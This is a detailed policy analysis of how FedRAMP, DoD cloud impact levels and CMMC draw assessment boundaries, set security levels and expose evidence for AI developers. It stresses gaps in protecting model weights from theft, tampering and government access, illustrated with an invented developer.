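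This argument is weaker when the developer is its own supplier. It manages the cluster, knows who has access, and could show an assessor the evidence. A backdoor that activates on one phrase is also hard to test for. I think FedRAMP's wording favours including the master copy and the system that releases it, though the training cluster is a closer call. The rule mentions none of them, so a developer that wants a small boundary could exclude all three.

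CMMC's boundary is clearer but less protective. A training cluster is out of scope if it never receives CUI, provides no security functions for CUI machines and has no connection to them. It stays out of scope even if the contractor later carries the weights trained on it into the CUI zone.

Whether a staff laptop is inside the FedRAMP boundary depends on what its user can reach. A laptop that administers the government service is inside because it is likely to affect federal data. A researcher's laptop that can read the master copy of the weights, but cannot change it or reach the government service, is probably outside.

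### Tampering and theft

FedRAMP's concern for integrity covers only part of what a developer needs, because corrupting a model requires permission to change its weights, while stealing it requires only permission to read them. A company might let five people replace the master copy and 300 people load it for experiments. If an assessor confirmed that only those five could alter the file, federal data would be well protected from tampering, but a thief could still get the weights by bribing or tricking any of the 300 people who can load them.

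Neither scheme covers the theft of only a model's weights. The weights of a general model are not federal customer data, because no agency supplied them, and they are not CUI unless a law or contract makes them so.

If a developer trains a model on agency data, the weights may contain parts of that data, and a thief who copies the weights gets those parts too. OpenAI avoids this problem in its government service by not training models on customer data.

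Weights that a company adapts under a defense contract may also be government information themselves. The Department of War's *About CMMC* quotes a definition of federal contract information that covers what a contractor generates for the government, and a model that DoD pays a company to adapt could easily fit it. CMMC would then apply to the adapted weights, at Level 1 or, if they also count as CUI, at Level 2.

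FedRAMP's incident rules treat theft the same way. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires a provider to determine whether each incident affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Providers must report only the incidents that meet this test. If a thief copied the weights from a government server and the provider could show that the thief never reached that data, FedRAMP would not require a report.

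The previous rule was broader and required reports of any actual or potential loss of confidentiality of the cloud service itself, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*. Stolen weights would probably have counted. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the final 2026 rules no longer require reports when the loss was only potential. This spares providers many reports of incidents in which nothing was lost, but an agency could keep using a model without learning that somebody had stolen it.

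Congress may have started to change this. Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 defense policy act directs DoD to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) explains that DoD must then add the framework to DFARS and CMMC, so that it binds contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. DoD must also weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

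The neighbouring section 1512 covers AI that DoD itself uses. It requires a policy on risks such as data poisoning and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. If DoD's framework for contractors lists weights as an asset to protect, CMMC would for the first time cover an asset because of its own value. It might still cover only the copies that a contractor uses for DoD.

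### An invented developer

A hypothetical developer has 3,000 staff and trains its models on one cluster. It keeps the master copy of its best model's weights in a storage system that researchers can read. The cluster stores the versions saved during training. The developer sells a commercial service and runs a separate FedRAMP-certified service for civilian agencies.

The company also has a defense contract to adapt the model for aircraft maintenance. Forty engineers do this work in an enclave, a separate group of machines that holds repair manuals marked CUI. The models in the commercial service, the government service and the enclave all started from the same weights.

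| Asset | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and safety classifiers on the government servers | Inside | Out of scope |
| Weights and safety classifiers on the commercial servers | Outside | Out of scope |
| Master copy of the weights | Arguable | Out of scope |
| Training cluster, saved versions of the weights and research code | Arguable | Out of scope |
| Weights, classifiers and manuals in the enclave | Outside | CUI assets |
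| Company-wide login system and its administrators | Inside if they control access to the government service | Security protection assets if they control access to the enclave |
| Laptops of the 40 enclave engineers | Outside | CUI assets, or out of scope if they only display a remote machine |
| Laptops of the other 2,960 staff | Outside, except those that administer the government service | Out of scope if separated from the enclave |

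The weights are in five places: the master storage, the training cluster, the commercial servers, the government servers and the enclave. The government servers are the only place an outside assessor is certain to examine. The enclave gets a full assessment against CMMC Level 2, but while CMMC's next phase is suspended, the developer does that assessment itself unless DoD selects the company for a government-led one.

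Outside assessors don't examine the commercial servers, which probably hold the most copies of the model file because they serve most of the customers. They examine the master storage and the training cluster only if the developer accepts the broader reading of FedRAMP's rule. Under the narrow reading, they see only one of the five places that hold the file, and a thief who copies it from any of the other four gets the same underlying model.

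The other four places may still be secure. The developer may guard the master copy far better than it guards the government servers, and may have hired a private firm to test that protection. FedRAMP lets a provider describe resources outside the boundary in a supplement to its certification package, as long as it clearly separates them from the certified service. An agency worried about stolen weights could ask for this supplement, but it would be the developer's own description.

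### Why companies keep boundaries small

Every asset inside the boundary costs money, because somebody has to list it, describe it, apply the controls, keep the evidence and answer the assessor's questions. In the invented company, bringing all 3,000 laptops up to Level 2 would be a much larger job than doing it for 40, and the other 2,960 employees don't need CUI.

A small boundary also lets researchers work faster. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) expect a provider to log changes to its service and, where reasonable, to make them by redeploying from version-controlled files instead of altering live machines. That suits a product used by agencies, but it would slow down a research team that changes its training code many times a day. Companies also have a less respectable reason to keep the boundary small, since assessors cannot find faults in machines they don't examine.

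FedRAMP has its own reasons to want small boundaries. It argued in its January 2025 draft that including services with a negligible effect on federal information burdens agencies and assessors as well as providers. In its 2026 rule, it tells providers to draw boundaries "narrowly enough" to avoid reviewing components that don't affect the service's security. Reviewing such components leaves assessors less time for the servers that hold agency data.

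Small defense contractors made a similar case to Congress at the House hearing in November 2026. According to MeriTalk, witnesses said inconsistent CUI markings lead companies to secure entire packages of data, and the systems that handle them, when only a small part needs protection. Two of them proposed shared online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive files without building their own systems. Another, the co-owner of a machining company, warned that engineering drawings are hard to divide without removing details suppliers need.

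The best argument for a small boundary is that isolation is itself a defence. An attacker who wants the repair manuals has to compromise one of 40 engineers or someone who administers their machines, and malicious software on a salesperson's laptop has no path to the enclave. The extra access restrictions on OpenAI's government service should help for a similar reason.

But isolating the enclave protects only the copies inside it. This works well for the manuals, which exist mainly there, while the weights were already in four other places before the 40 engineers received their copy. To protect the weights equally well, the developer would have to isolate the master copy and the training cluster and sharply limit copies elsewhere. Neither CMMC nor FedRAMP requires this, and the work on the government's enclave does little to advance it.

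### Where boundaries fail

An assessment boundary can look clean on a diagram and still leave attackers a way into the system. *What Is a FedRAMP Authorization Boundary* (2026), from the vendor Knox Systems, warns that a boundary drawn too narrowly omits dependencies that later surface in independent testing. When CMMC relies on self-assessment, a contractor may have no independent test to reveal those dependencies.

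Enclaves often share administrators with other networks. Suppose the person who manages accounts in the 40-person enclave also manages accounts for the research network, from the same laptop. An attacker who takes over that laptop can reach both. Under CMMC, the administrator is a security protection asset and belongs in scope. If the security plan lists the 40 engineers and nobody from central IT, it probably omits the people with the most access.

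DoD also treats a central security team that serves several business units as an external service provider if the team holds CUI or security data, such as the enclave's logs and settings, even though it belongs to the same company. The assessment then covers the team's services. Extending it beyond the enclave makes sense because those logs and settings would help an attacker plan a way in.

Build systems, which turn engineers' code into the software that runs on servers, are easier to overlook. If the commercial and government services both get their software from one build system, anyone who can tamper with it can change the government service without logging in to it. FedRAMP's preference for redeploying from stored files makes the build system even more important. The build system clearly meets the test for harm to federal data, so a scope document that omits it is wrong, whether or not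 the training cluster belongs in scope.

AI developers have an unusual version of this problem because they regularly bring very large weight files in from outside the boundary. A developer can compare a file's digital fingerprint before and after the transfer to confirm that nobody changed it on the way. This check can't detect whether someone tampered with the weights earlier, during training.

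The transfer method can also change what is in scope. DoD counts two systems as physically separate if they have no connection and people move data between them by hand, for example on a USB drive. An engineer could carry new weights into the enclave this way and leave the training cluster out of scope. If the developer instead set up a network link that delivered new weights every night, it would have to show that the link could not carry CUI back. Adding the link may also count as a significant change to the boundary, which requires a new assessment.

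Weights that leave the enclave are a more serious problem. After the 40 engineers have trained the model on repair manuals, their colleagues may want to use the improved version for other work. If the model has memorized passages from the manuals, copying it to the research storage also copies CUI there. The storage system and any cluster that loaded the model would then be CUI assets, but the developer's inventory would still list them as out of scope.

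## Choosing a level and reading the attackers it assumes

Once a developer has drawn its boundary, the level determines how strong the controls inside it must be. All three schemes base the level on the government's information. FedRAMP uses the harm that losing it would cause, DoD's impact levels combine harm with sensitivity, and CMMC mainly uses the type of information. None starts from a list of attackers, so a developer has to infer which attackers each level assumes from its requirements.

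### Grading by harm

FedRAMP's Low, Moderate and High levels rest on two federal standards, FIPS 199 and FIPS 200. The first, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), asks an agency to estimate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability:

- Low means a limited adverse effect, such as minor financial loss or a noticeable drop in how well the agency does its main work.
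- Moderate means a serious effect, such as significant financial loss, or significant harm to people that stops short of death or life-threatening injury.
- High means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as deaths or an agency that can no longer perform one of its primary functions.

The agency grades each type of information in the system for each of the three losses, then gives the system the highest grade for each loss. FIPS 200, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), sets the system's overall level at the highest of those three grades. NIST uses the highest grade because the three losses are connected. For example, someone who can alter a password file will soon be able to read everything else.

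Suppose an agency wants a chat service that its staff will use to draft text for the public website, ask about routine office administration, and summarize companies' bids before the agency awards a contract. The grades below are similar to those in NIST's examples.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for the public website | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
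| Office administration | Low | Low | Low |
| Bids before a contract award | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| The chat service as a whole | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The highest grade in the last row is Moderate, so the agency needs a service certified at FedRAMP Moderate. If the agency also let investigators upload sensitive case files, which NIST grades High for confidentiality, the whole service would need the High baseline.

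This calculation leaves out the model's weights. NIST requires system information, such as password files and encryption keys, to be protected at the same level as the most sensitive user data on the system. It does not grade running programs separately, because it assumes the grades for the information already reflect the worst case. That assumption fits an AI service poorly, because the weights may be worth far more than anything users type. A service that handled only office administration would be rated Low even if it ran the developer's most capable model.

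An agency has some room to raise the grade. In one of NIST's examples, the managers of a power plant raise confidentiality from Low to Moderate because disclosing system-level information could do more harm than the first grade reflected. NIST also tells agencies to consider the overall national interest, and an agency could argue that a foreign government's theft of the weights would damage that interest. But an agency has little reason of its own to argue this, since it loses almost nothing if a thief takes the weights but not the agency's data.

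### DoD's impact levels

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines four DoD cloud levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Level | Information | Controls | Who may share the service | How DoD users connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified information that is not CUI | FedRAMP Moderate | Anyone, including the public | Internet |
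| IL4 | CUI and other nonpublic mission data | FedRAMP Moderate plus DoD's additions | Federal, state, local and tribal governments and companies that support them; sometimes other companies | Mostly through DoD's unclassified network |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus DoD's additions | Federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them | Mostly through DoD's unclassified network |
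| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | FedRAMP High plus DoD's additions, including controls for classified systems | Federal agencies and contractors that run Secret systems | DoD's Secret network or other approved circuits |

The choice between IL4 and IL5 partly depends on judgement. The guide describes the harm at both levels as "serious", which is FIPS 199's word for Moderate, yet IL5 starts from the High baseline. National security systems must use IL5 or above. For other CUI, the official responsible for the mission decides. Availability hardly affects the level, and a DoD office that needs a service to stay available must put that in its contract.

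A provider that already has FedRAMP High can get IL4 with much less work. DISA accepts the existing approval after a general readiness check and a review of the provider's security clearance policy, though some data may require more controls. A developer that runs its own application on an authorized host needs its own provisional authorization, even though it inherits many of the host's controls.

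The guide's impact levels also add rules that FedRAMP's baselines lack, covering the location and legal jurisdiction of DoD's data, the separation of systems at different levels, and background investigations for the provider's staff. IL6 requires complete separation, so the provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to the service. It must also obtain clearances for its facilities and staff and have a contract with DoD or another federal agency. DISA still expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one. An AI developer could therefore be running the same weights in a cleared facility and on ordinary commercial servers.

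These rules are a better guide to the attackers DoD has in mind than the harm grades are. Limits on who may share a service make sense if one customer might attack another, as do background investigations if staff might be disloyal. DISA also wants six months' notice before a provider changes owners, so that DISA can review the risk and customers have time to move their data. The notice would help if a hostile buyer tried to get DoD's information by acquiring the company that holds it.

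### CMMC's levels

Under CMMC, a DoD program manager chooses the level for each contract. Federal contract information calls for Level 1, and controlled unclassified information calls for Level 2. DoD generally reserves Level 3 for its most critical programs and technologies. The program manager also weighs the importance of the mission, the type of technology, the threat of losing the information, and the damage that security weaknesses could cause. An AI developer could therefore hold similar documents at Level 2 for one contract and Level 3 for another.

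Among the criteria in the three grading methods, "threat of loss" comes closest to addressing who might attack, but DoD does not explain how a program manager should measure it.

Level 3's 24 requirements still come from the superseded 2021 edition of SP 800-172. They matter here mainly for the attacker they describe, because DoD has suspended the first phase in which it could have required Level 3.

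### Scoring controls against attack techniques

FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* (2022) describes how to rank NIST's controls by how much they help against current threats. FedRAMP developed the method with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend federal networks.

The first round of scoring compared the controls with more than 200 techniques in a National Security Agency framework and took almost a year. For the current edition of the catalogue, the team switched to version 8.2 of MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' methods, with 686 pairs of tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting a first foothold, and a technique is a way of achieving it. To save time, the team started from an existing mapping between NIST's controls and ATT&CK and filled the gaps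 with its own scores.

The scoring has four steps:

1. The team splits each control into items that an assessor can check separately.
2. For each technique, experts rate how well an item protects against it, detects it and responds to it. They exchange arguments until they agree on a rating of limited, moderate or significant, or decide that the item does not apply.
3. They weight protection at 0.4 and detection and response at 0.3 each, add the three together, and multiply by the technique's value on a "heat map" that CISA updates as threats change.
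4. They add up the results for every technique to get the item's protection value.

For one item, the calculation is:

protection value = sum over techniques of heat × (0.4 × protect + 0.3 × detect + 0.3 × respond)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technique has a heat value of 5 and an item rates 3 for protection, 1 for detection and 0 for response. The technique then adds 5 × (1.2 + 0.3) = 7.5 to the item's score.

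A control's score is the sum of the distinct scores among its items. AC-2, which covers managing user accounts, has eleven items. Eight score 63.25 and three score 20.63, so AC-2 gets 63.25 + 20.63 = 83.88. Adding only the distinct scores keeps a control from ranking higher just because NIST divided it into many parts.

This method tries to choose controls by looking at attackers, but it has two limitations for a developer worried about theft of its weights. The formula has no term for the value of what the attacker steals. It also favours controls that work against many prevalent techniques, so a defence against one rare and expensive attack will probably score badly, even if an intelligence service would use that attack against a frontier model. FedRAMP suggested that organizations could use the ranking to assess only the controls above a threshold, which would make the second limitation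 worse.

It is unclear how much the scores changed FedRAMP's baselines. The methodology lists "inform updates to future control baselines" only as a possible use. *Threat Analysis*, a description of the project that accompanies the scoring data, says the results did inform the updates to the Rev5 baselines. "Inform" could mean that the scores decided which controls stayed, or only that someone consulted them.

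### Advanced persistent threats

SP 800-172 addresses the advanced persistent threat, an attacker with skill and money. The definition that the Department of Defense takes from NIST also describes an attacker that combines cyber, physical and deceptive methods, pursues its goals repeatedly over a long period, and adapts when defenders resist. It may want to steal information, undermine a mission, or only establish itself in a network so that it can do either later.

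The definition does not mention nationality. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, from the law firm Wiley, says the term generally refers to attackers associated with states such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An American intelligence agency would also fit the definition if judged only by ability. But the requirements exist to protect the US government's information, so there was no reason to treat that government as an attacker. A contractor at Level 3 must also use any threat intelligence that DoD provides, which is unlikely to include warnings about DoD itself.

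Level 3 adds several kinds of defence to the requirements of SP 800-171:

- The contractor must run a security operations center around the clock and have a response team that it can deploy within 24 hours.
- It must hunt for intruders who have already evaded its existing controls.
- It must allow access only from equipment that it owns, provisions or issues.
- It must isolate systems physically or logically, and use secure transfer methods between connected systems in different security domains.
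- It must use cryptographic signatures or a similar mechanism to verify that nobody has altered its essential software.
- It must run a penetration test, in which experts try to break in, at least once a year.

Many of these defences are designed for cases where prevention fails, which is sensible against an attacker who keeps trying for years. An AI developer would want most of them around its training cluster and the master copy of its weights, both of which usually fall outside CMMC's boundary.

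### Insiders and suppliers

All three schemes assume some staff will be untrustworthy. FIPS 200 requires organizations to ensure that people in positions of responsibility are trustworthy, to protect systems when someone leaves or changes jobs, and to punish people who break security rules. Under CMMC Level 2, contractors must screen people before giving them access to systems with CUI and train staff to recognize signs of an insider threat. Level 3 also requires contractors to protect systems if damaging information emerges about someone with access to CUI. DISA's guide extends DoD's insider threat program, which monitors user activity, to cloud services.

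These measures work best against an insider who shows warning signs, such as a criminal record or suspicious behaviour. They do less to stop an engineer with a clean record who accepts a bribe. Requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights would make this theft harder, but Level 3's 24 requirements don't include two-person approval for any action.

CMMC also bases screening on access to the government's data. In the invented company described earlier, it would require screening for the 40 engineers in the enclave, but not for researchers who can read the master copy of the weights and have no access to CUI.

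The rules on suppliers are strictest for companies that handle the government's information directly. CMMC covers subcontractors as well as prime contractors. DISA applies its guide to every layer of a cloud service, so if a chat application runs on one company's cloud in another company's data center, all three companies have to meet requirements. The provider must disclose the other cloud services it uses, and it can lose its authorization if one of them loses its own.

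Suppliers of parts and software are harder to cover, because they may never see the government's data. FIPS 200 requires organizations to ensure that outside providers use adequate security, and SP 800-53 has a family of controls for supply chain risk. CMMC Level 3 adds a requirement that explicitly tells contractors to assess and monitor the risks from their suppliers and to update their plans for managing those risks at least once a year. This requirement should cover the chips in an enclave and the software that runs the model. It may not cover training data, which an attacker could use to plant a backdoor, because training data is not obviously a "system component".

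### How far the schemes leave room for a threat model

The control sets are more than checklists. They have a threat model, but it concerns harm to the government's information. SP 800-172 describes its attacker in detail, FedRAMP scored controls against hundreds of techniques, and DoD's rules on sharing and staffing make sense only if somebody considered who might attack. NIST also says in FIPS 199 that organizations should combine the harm grades with information about threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk.

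The schemes also require operators to assess their own risks. FIPS 200 requires periodic risk assessments that cover harm to the organization's own assets and reputation. DoD's rule defines risk assessment to include threat analysis. A developer could reasonably list its weights among those assets and foreign intelligence services among the threats. At Level 3, the contractor must also use threat intelligence when designing its systems and record in its security plan which security solution it chose, why, and what risk it found.

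However, these provisions do not require a developer to assess the risk of weight theft. A competent risk assessment that covered only federal data could meet the requirement.

Organizations can also tailor a baseline, which means adjusting it to suit a particular system. NIST expects them to do this, but they must use every control unless NIST's guidance allows a specific exception. The baseline is a minimum, so they can always add controls.

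FedRAMP gives providers less discretion than NIST does because it sets many of the values that the Rev5 controls leave open. If every provider chose its own values, each agency would have to decide whether they were acceptable, and a shared approval would save much less work. DoD adjusts some of the values for its impact levels.

CMMC is even stricter about omitting requirements. A contractor cannot drop one of the 110 Level 2 requirements just because its own analysis suggests the money would do more good elsewhere. It can set some details, such as how often to repeat a periodic task, but it must repeat the task at least once a year. At Level 3, DoD sets these details. DoD may allow lasting exceptions for specialized assets, such as test equipment, if the contractor documents them. Senior acquisition officials can also waive CMMC for a contract in very limited circumstances, though the contractor's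 underlying security duties remain.

A developer can therefore add protections beyond what the schemes require, but it has very little freedom to replace the required controls with different ones. It must pay for any extra protection on top of the required controls, and the extra protection doesn't earn it a higher level.

### Attackers by level

The table below summarizes the levels. The third column is partly inference, because most levels have no named attackers. A "weight thief" is someone who copies the weights and leaves the government's information alone. A "home-state attacker" is an agency or official of the developer's own government acting against the developer's interests or without its consent.

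| Level | Information protected | Attackers named or implied | Attackers not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Low | Information whose loss would do limited harm | Criminals, foreign intelligence services, untrustworthy staff | Weight thieves, home-state attackers |
| FedRAMP Moderate | Information whose loss would do serious harm | Criminals and foreign intelligence services, especially those using common techniques; untrustworthy staff | Weight thieves, home-state attackers |
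| FedRAMP High | Information whose loss would do severe or catastrophic harm | Criminals and foreign intelligence services, especially those using common techniques; untrustworthy staff | Weight thieves, home-state attackers |
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified information that is not CUI | The attackers implied by FedRAMP Moderate | Weight thieves, home-state attackers |
| IL4 | CUI and nonpublic mission data | Foreign intelligence services, disloyal provider staff, hostile customers or owners | Weight thieves, home-state attackers |
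| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | Foreign intelligence services, disloyal provider staff, hostile customers or owners | Weight thieves, home-state attackers |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Foreign intelligence services, uncleared staff, anyone attacking from the internet or the provider's commercial systems | Weight thieves, home-state attackers |
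| CMMC Level 1 | Federal contract information | Outsiders using basic methods | Weight thieves, home-state attackers, advanced persistent threats, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers |
| CMMC Level 2 | CUI | Outsiders, untrustworthy staff | Weight thieves, home-state attackers, advanced persistent threats, compromised suppliers of parts and software |
| CMMC Level 3 | CUI in the most critical programs | Advanced persistent threats, untrustworthy staff, compromised suppliers | Weight thieves, home-state attackers |

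## Going through assessment: what assessors and agencies can see

After a developer settles its boundary and level, it has to describe its defences and list their shortcomings. A FedRAMP package containing this information can go to any agency considering the service, while most of the evidence behind a CMMC status stays in the contractor's own files.

### What the developer hands over

Under Rev5, FedRAMP's older route, the provider writes a system security plan, often several hundred pages long, with diagrams of the network and its data flows. A private assessor tests the service and writes a report that includes vulnerability scans and penetration test results. The provider also keeps a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses and a date for fixing each one. After approval, the provider has traditionally sent new scan results and an updated list every month.

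OpenAI's online package for the 20x route covers the scope and evidence described earlier, the supported features, and how OpenAI and the customer divide responsibilities. Agencies request access by email.

| Route | What the developer provides | Who sees it | Where the detailed evidence stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Rev5 | Security plan, diagrams, inventory, scans, penetration test report, open weaknesses | Private assessor, FedRAMP, interested agencies | A government repository or the provider's own |
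| FedRAMP 20x | Scope, evidence for the indicators, validation results | Private assessor, FedRAMP, interested agencies | The provider's portal |
| DoD impact level | The FedRAMP package plus evidence on DoD's additions | Private assessor, DISA, DoD offices that want the service | DoD's systems, as well as wherever the FedRAMP package is |
| CMMC Level 2, outside certificate | Security plan, records, interviews, demonstrations | Private assessor; DoD gets the results | The contractor's files |
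| CMMC Level 2, self-assessment | A score and a yearly affirmation | DoD | The contractor's files |
| Government assessment against SP 800-171 | Security plan, records, discussions and, in the most thorough kind, demonstrations | A DoD team | The contractor's files and DoD's |

DoD receives little information from CMMC's outside certification. Under DoD's 2024 rule, the contractor shows its evidence to the assessor but keeps the files itself for six years. The contractor also calculates a digital fingerprint of each file, and the assessor uploads the fingerprints to a DoD database with the results. If DoD later doubts the assessment, it can ask for the files and use the fingerprints to check that nobody has altered them. Until then, it doesn't have to store files such as the contractor's network diagrams.

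### Assessors, government teams and customers

The private assessor usually learns the most about how the system runs day to day. Its staff read the full security plan, interview administrators and watch them demonstrate the controls. On the FedRAMP routes, they also test the service directly. The developer chooses and pays the assessor, so it can negotiate where the work happens and what the assessor keeps. But the developer still has to trust the assessor, which is worth attacking because it holds similar information about many other clients.

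Government teams vary more in what they see. FedRAMP's staff mostly read what the provider and its assessor have written. DoD can send its own people to a contractor, and DFARS (2025) describes two kinds of government assessment. In a Medium Assessment, officials review the contractor's self-assessment, study its documents and discuss them with its staff. A High Assessment adds verification and demonstrations to confirm that the contractor has implemented the requirements as its security plan describes. The contractor then has 14 business days to dispute the findings or show that it meets a requirement the team did not observe.

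DoD also labels its confidence in each score as "High" for a High Assessment, "Medium" for a Medium Assessment, and "Low" for a self-assessment.

Customer agencies can see much more under FedRAMP than under CMMC. An agency that wants a FedRAMP service can read the package, including the weaknesses. A DoD office that hires a contractor normally sees an entry in the department's supplier database. For an SP 800-171 assessment, the entry gives the standard, who did the assessment, the date, the total score and the date by which the contractor expects to reach the full 110 points. It leaves out the results for individual requirements, so the office can't tell from the entry whether a contractor with 105 points is missing five minor requirements or a single major one.

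A civilian agency buying a chatbot can therefore know far more about the seller's defences than a military program office knows about the company adapting a model to the office's repair manuals. This is odd, because the manuals are probably more sensitive than much of what civilian staff type into a chatbot.

### DoD's rights of access

Three contract clauses let DoD see more than the developer chose to put in its package. DoD rewrote parts of its purchasing rules in 2026, so a developer should check which version of the clauses its contract contains.

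| Clause | What DoD can obtain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 252.204-7012 | Incident reports within 72 hours, images of affected systems, access for forensic analysis | In force |
| 252.204-7020 | Access to facilities, systems and staff for Medium and High Assessments | Replaced in new contracts by 252.240-7997, which keeps the access right |
| 252.239-7010 | Access to government data, staff and facilities for audits, investigations and inspections | In the published DFARS as of May 2026, but DoD has revised the surrounding part |

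DoD made these changes through class deviations. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* describes most of the changes as nominal. The deviations renumbered 7020 as 7997 and deleted a companion provision, 252.204-7019. According to Summit 7's *DFARS 7997 (7020)*, a compliance vendor's guide, the renumbered clause drops the basic self-assessment but still gives the government access to facilities, systems and personnel. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), issued in July, contracting officers must use both 7012 and 7997, except in purchases solely of off-the-shelf products.

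The cloud clause is less settled. The Department of War's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 39* has required contracting officers to use revised rules for buying information technology since February 1, 2026, so a new contract may not repeat the published 7010 clause word for word.

#### After an incident

The right to examine contractors' equipment goes back to a 2013 defense policy act. According to the Federal Register, the act required contractors with security clearances to report intrusions and allowed DoD personnel access to equipment and information so that they could assess the damage. DoD put this into its purchasing rules in 2015, along with new rules for cloud services. Under the current clause and DoD's instructions to its contracting officers, the process works like this:

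1. The contractor reports the incident to DoD within 72 hours of discovering it and sends any malicious software it has isolated to the DoD Cyber Crime Center.
2. The center emails the report, encrypted, to the contracting officers for the contracts it affects. They tell the offices that the contractor is working for.
3. The contractor preserves images of the affected systems, which are complete copies of their storage, and the relevant network traffic. It keeps them for at least 90 days after the report so that DoD can decide whether it wants them.
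4. If one of those offices wants the storage devices or other information, the contracting officer asks for them in writing.
5. If an office asks whether the contractor was complying with the clause, the contracting officer obtains a description of how the contractor implemented SP 800-171. The resulting assessment goes to that office, DoD's chief information officer and the other contracting officers named in the report.

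One intrusion can therefore put an account of the company's defences in front of several DoD offices that had previously seen only a score.

A cyber incident can also give DoD access beyond the assessment boundary. DFARS clause 7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires the contractor to look for compromised defense information on its other systems if the attacker may have reached them. If an attacker takes over the laptop of an administrator who works in both the invented company's enclave and its research network, the company has to examine the training cluster, even though it was out of scope for CMMC. If the attacker got in, the company may have to preserve images of the storage that holds its most valuable weights.

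It is less clear whether DoD could demand those images. The clause defines "media" as devices that hold covered defense information, which would exclude the research storage. But if DoD decides to conduct a damage assessment, the clause requires the contractor to provide all the damage assessment information it gathered when preserving images. DoD can also ask for any additional information or equipment "necessary to conduct a forensic analysis". A company could reasonably argue that investigators need the access logs and not a working copy of the model, but it would have to argue this during an emergency, with a customer it wants to keep.

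The copy in the enclave has less protection. If the weights share a disk with the repair manuals, the disk clearly counts as media, and DoD can request it after any incident that affects the disk. The clause requires the contractor to keep the images for a minimum time but sets no deadline for DoD to return or destroy what it receives.

#### Audits of cloud services

DFARS's *Cloud Computing Services* (2023) allows DoD access even when no incident has occurred. For an audit, investigation, inspection or similar activity authorized by law or regulation, the provider must give the government access to all government data, staff who work on the contract, and any of its facilities that hold government data. DFARS's *239.7602-1 General* also calls for suitable contract terms requiring providers to cooperate with system-wide searches for these purposes.

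If a developer serves DoD from the same data center as its commercial customers, the right of physical access covers that building, but it doesn't automatically include a right to copy the model. The clause distinguishes government data from the provider's own, and it excludes software and algorithms "not uniquely applied to the Government data". The weights of a general model should count as the provider's own, though those of a model trained on DoD's documents might not.

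The clause also requires the provider to report every cyber incident related to the cloud service, including theft of the model weights alone, which FedRAMP's narrower reporting rule might not cover. The DoD clause therefore gives the customer more information about a threat that matters mainly to the developer.

### Limits on what the government may do with the material

Clause 7012 requires the government to protect a contractor's trade secrets, and other commercial information the contractor doesn't customarily share, against unauthorized use or release. When the government makes an authorized release, it must try to include only what the recipient needs. The contractor must mark the material as proprietary as far as it can.

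The list of authorized releases is long, however. DoD may send such information outside the department:

- to organizations whose missions it may affect;
- to organizations that can help diagnose, detect or mitigate incidents;
- to government bodies that conduct counterintelligence or law-enforcement investigations;
- for national security purposes, which include sharing with other defense companies in DoD's cyber program;
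- to support contractors working on these activities.

DoD may therefore share what it learns from an incident with law-enforcement and counterintelligence bodies, including the FBI, which does both kinds of work. An intelligence agency with no investigation of its own could probably qualify under "national security purposes". The clause doesn't require DoD to get the contractor's consent or to notify the contractor afterwards.

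The limits are looser still for information created by or for DoD, including the incident report itself. DoD may release it for "any other lawful Government purpose or activity", subject to other laws and policies. If DoD had paid the invented company to adapt its model, a government lawyer could argue that the adapted weights belong in this category. The company's licence might rule that out, but it would be better to settle the question in the contract, before any break-in.

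Material from assessments has tighter limits than material from incidents. Under the published text of 7020, DoD keeps the additional documents from a High Assessment as CUI for internal use and shields them from public records requests where an exemption applies. But DoD includes the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, so restricting the material to internal use doesn't by itself keep it from intelligence agencies. Rules on handling CUI still restrict who may read the file and why.

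Support contractors face the strictest rules. They may use another company's incident information only to advise the government on this work, and the company that reported the incident can sue them if they misuse it. Clause 7012 doesn't give that company a similar right to sue an agency. The published cloud clause has no comparable section. It restricts how the provider uses the government's data, but not how the government uses what its auditors learn about the provider. General laws still apply, including the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization.

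FedRAMP evidence can reach law enforcement by a simpler route. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security buy cloud services like any other agency, so if either is considering an AI service, its staff have an ordinary reason to ask for the security package. The people who choose software for the FBI are not the people who would want a copy of a model, but once the agency has the package, the developer depends on it to keep the package from those who would.

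### How much the file would help an attacker

An attacker can use a list of open weaknesses to decide where to start. The security plan may be more useful over time, because companies fix individual flaws within months but rarely redesign their networks. If a company-wide login system controls access to a government service, the plan for that service would describe it, and the same logins may open the research network. An attacker who wanted the master copy of the weights could therefore learn something useful from a package that doesn't mention the weights.

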